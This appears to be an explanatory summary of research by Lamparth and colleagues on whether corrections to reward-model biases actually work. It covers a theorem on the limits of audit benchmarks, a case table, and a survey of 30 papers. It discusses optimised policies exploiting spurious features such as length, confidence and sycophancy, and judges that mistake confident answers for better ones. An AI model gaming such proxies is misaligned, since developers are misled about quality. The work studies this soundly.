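Lamparth and colleagues prove that no benchmark based only on audit data can reliably tell the outcomes apart. Their proof keeps the audit data, the reward model, the correction, true quality and β fixed, and changes only the reference policy. Every score calculated from the audit data is then identical, even if the developer knows the true quality of each audit answer. But different reference policies can lead to different outcomes, as in these cases with the earlier reward of length plus confidence plus quality:

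| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the published proof, the correlation in the first column is +0.5 for the two middle cases, so the other spurious feature becomes less common. That satisfies the formal definition of substitution, but developers worry about the other feature becoming more common. The proof also works with the negative correlation, which produces that result.

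The theorem assumes that the audit answers come from a different distribution than the reference policy's answers. If they come from the reference policy and the developer knows β, the developer can estimate the outcome by weighting each answer in proportion to e^(r/β). This works poorly if the optimised policy mostly writes answers that are rare in the audit data.

The theorem also shows only that audits can fail, not how often they do. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models of varying accuracy and optimised policies against them. The correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and the results of optimisation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Audit scores are therefore useful for comparing reward models, though a good score doesn't guarantee that a particular correction worked.

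A correction that changes the spread of the scores can change the policy without affecting the result of a benchmark that only checks which answer scores higher. For example, halving every score leaves the order of the answers unchanged, but the policy behaves as if the KL penalty had doubled. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after a correction.

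Their second theorem is that a developer can identify the outcome by measuring true quality and every listed spurious feature in answers from both optimised policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the outcomes are defined by changes in these quantities. The theorem assumes that both policies are exactly optimal, that the developer can measure true quality, and that the list of spurious features is complete. With a finite number of answers, the developer also has to decide how large a change must be to count.

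Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-n sampling or a short training run, with at least two different reference policies. The developer should then report changes in correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. These measurements would have revealed the fall in TriviaQA accuracy, but a good result would rule out substitution only for the features measured.

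Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported enough to show that its correction succeeded by the survey's criteria. Five of the corrections lowered quality in at least one setting, although the evidence for two comes from the new best-of-n tests. Another twelve papers reported better answers from the optimised policy but did not measure a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the quality of the policy's answers. None of the 30 measured confidence in those answers.

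Many of the corrections may still have worked, and a developer can have good reason to use one that clearly improves answers without checking every possible side effect. The missing measurements are also harder to make for some tasks. A developer can check trivia answers or code against known results, but for open-ended advice the best available measure of quality is usually a human or automatic judge. A judge who prefers confident answers could mistake harmful substitution for an improvement.
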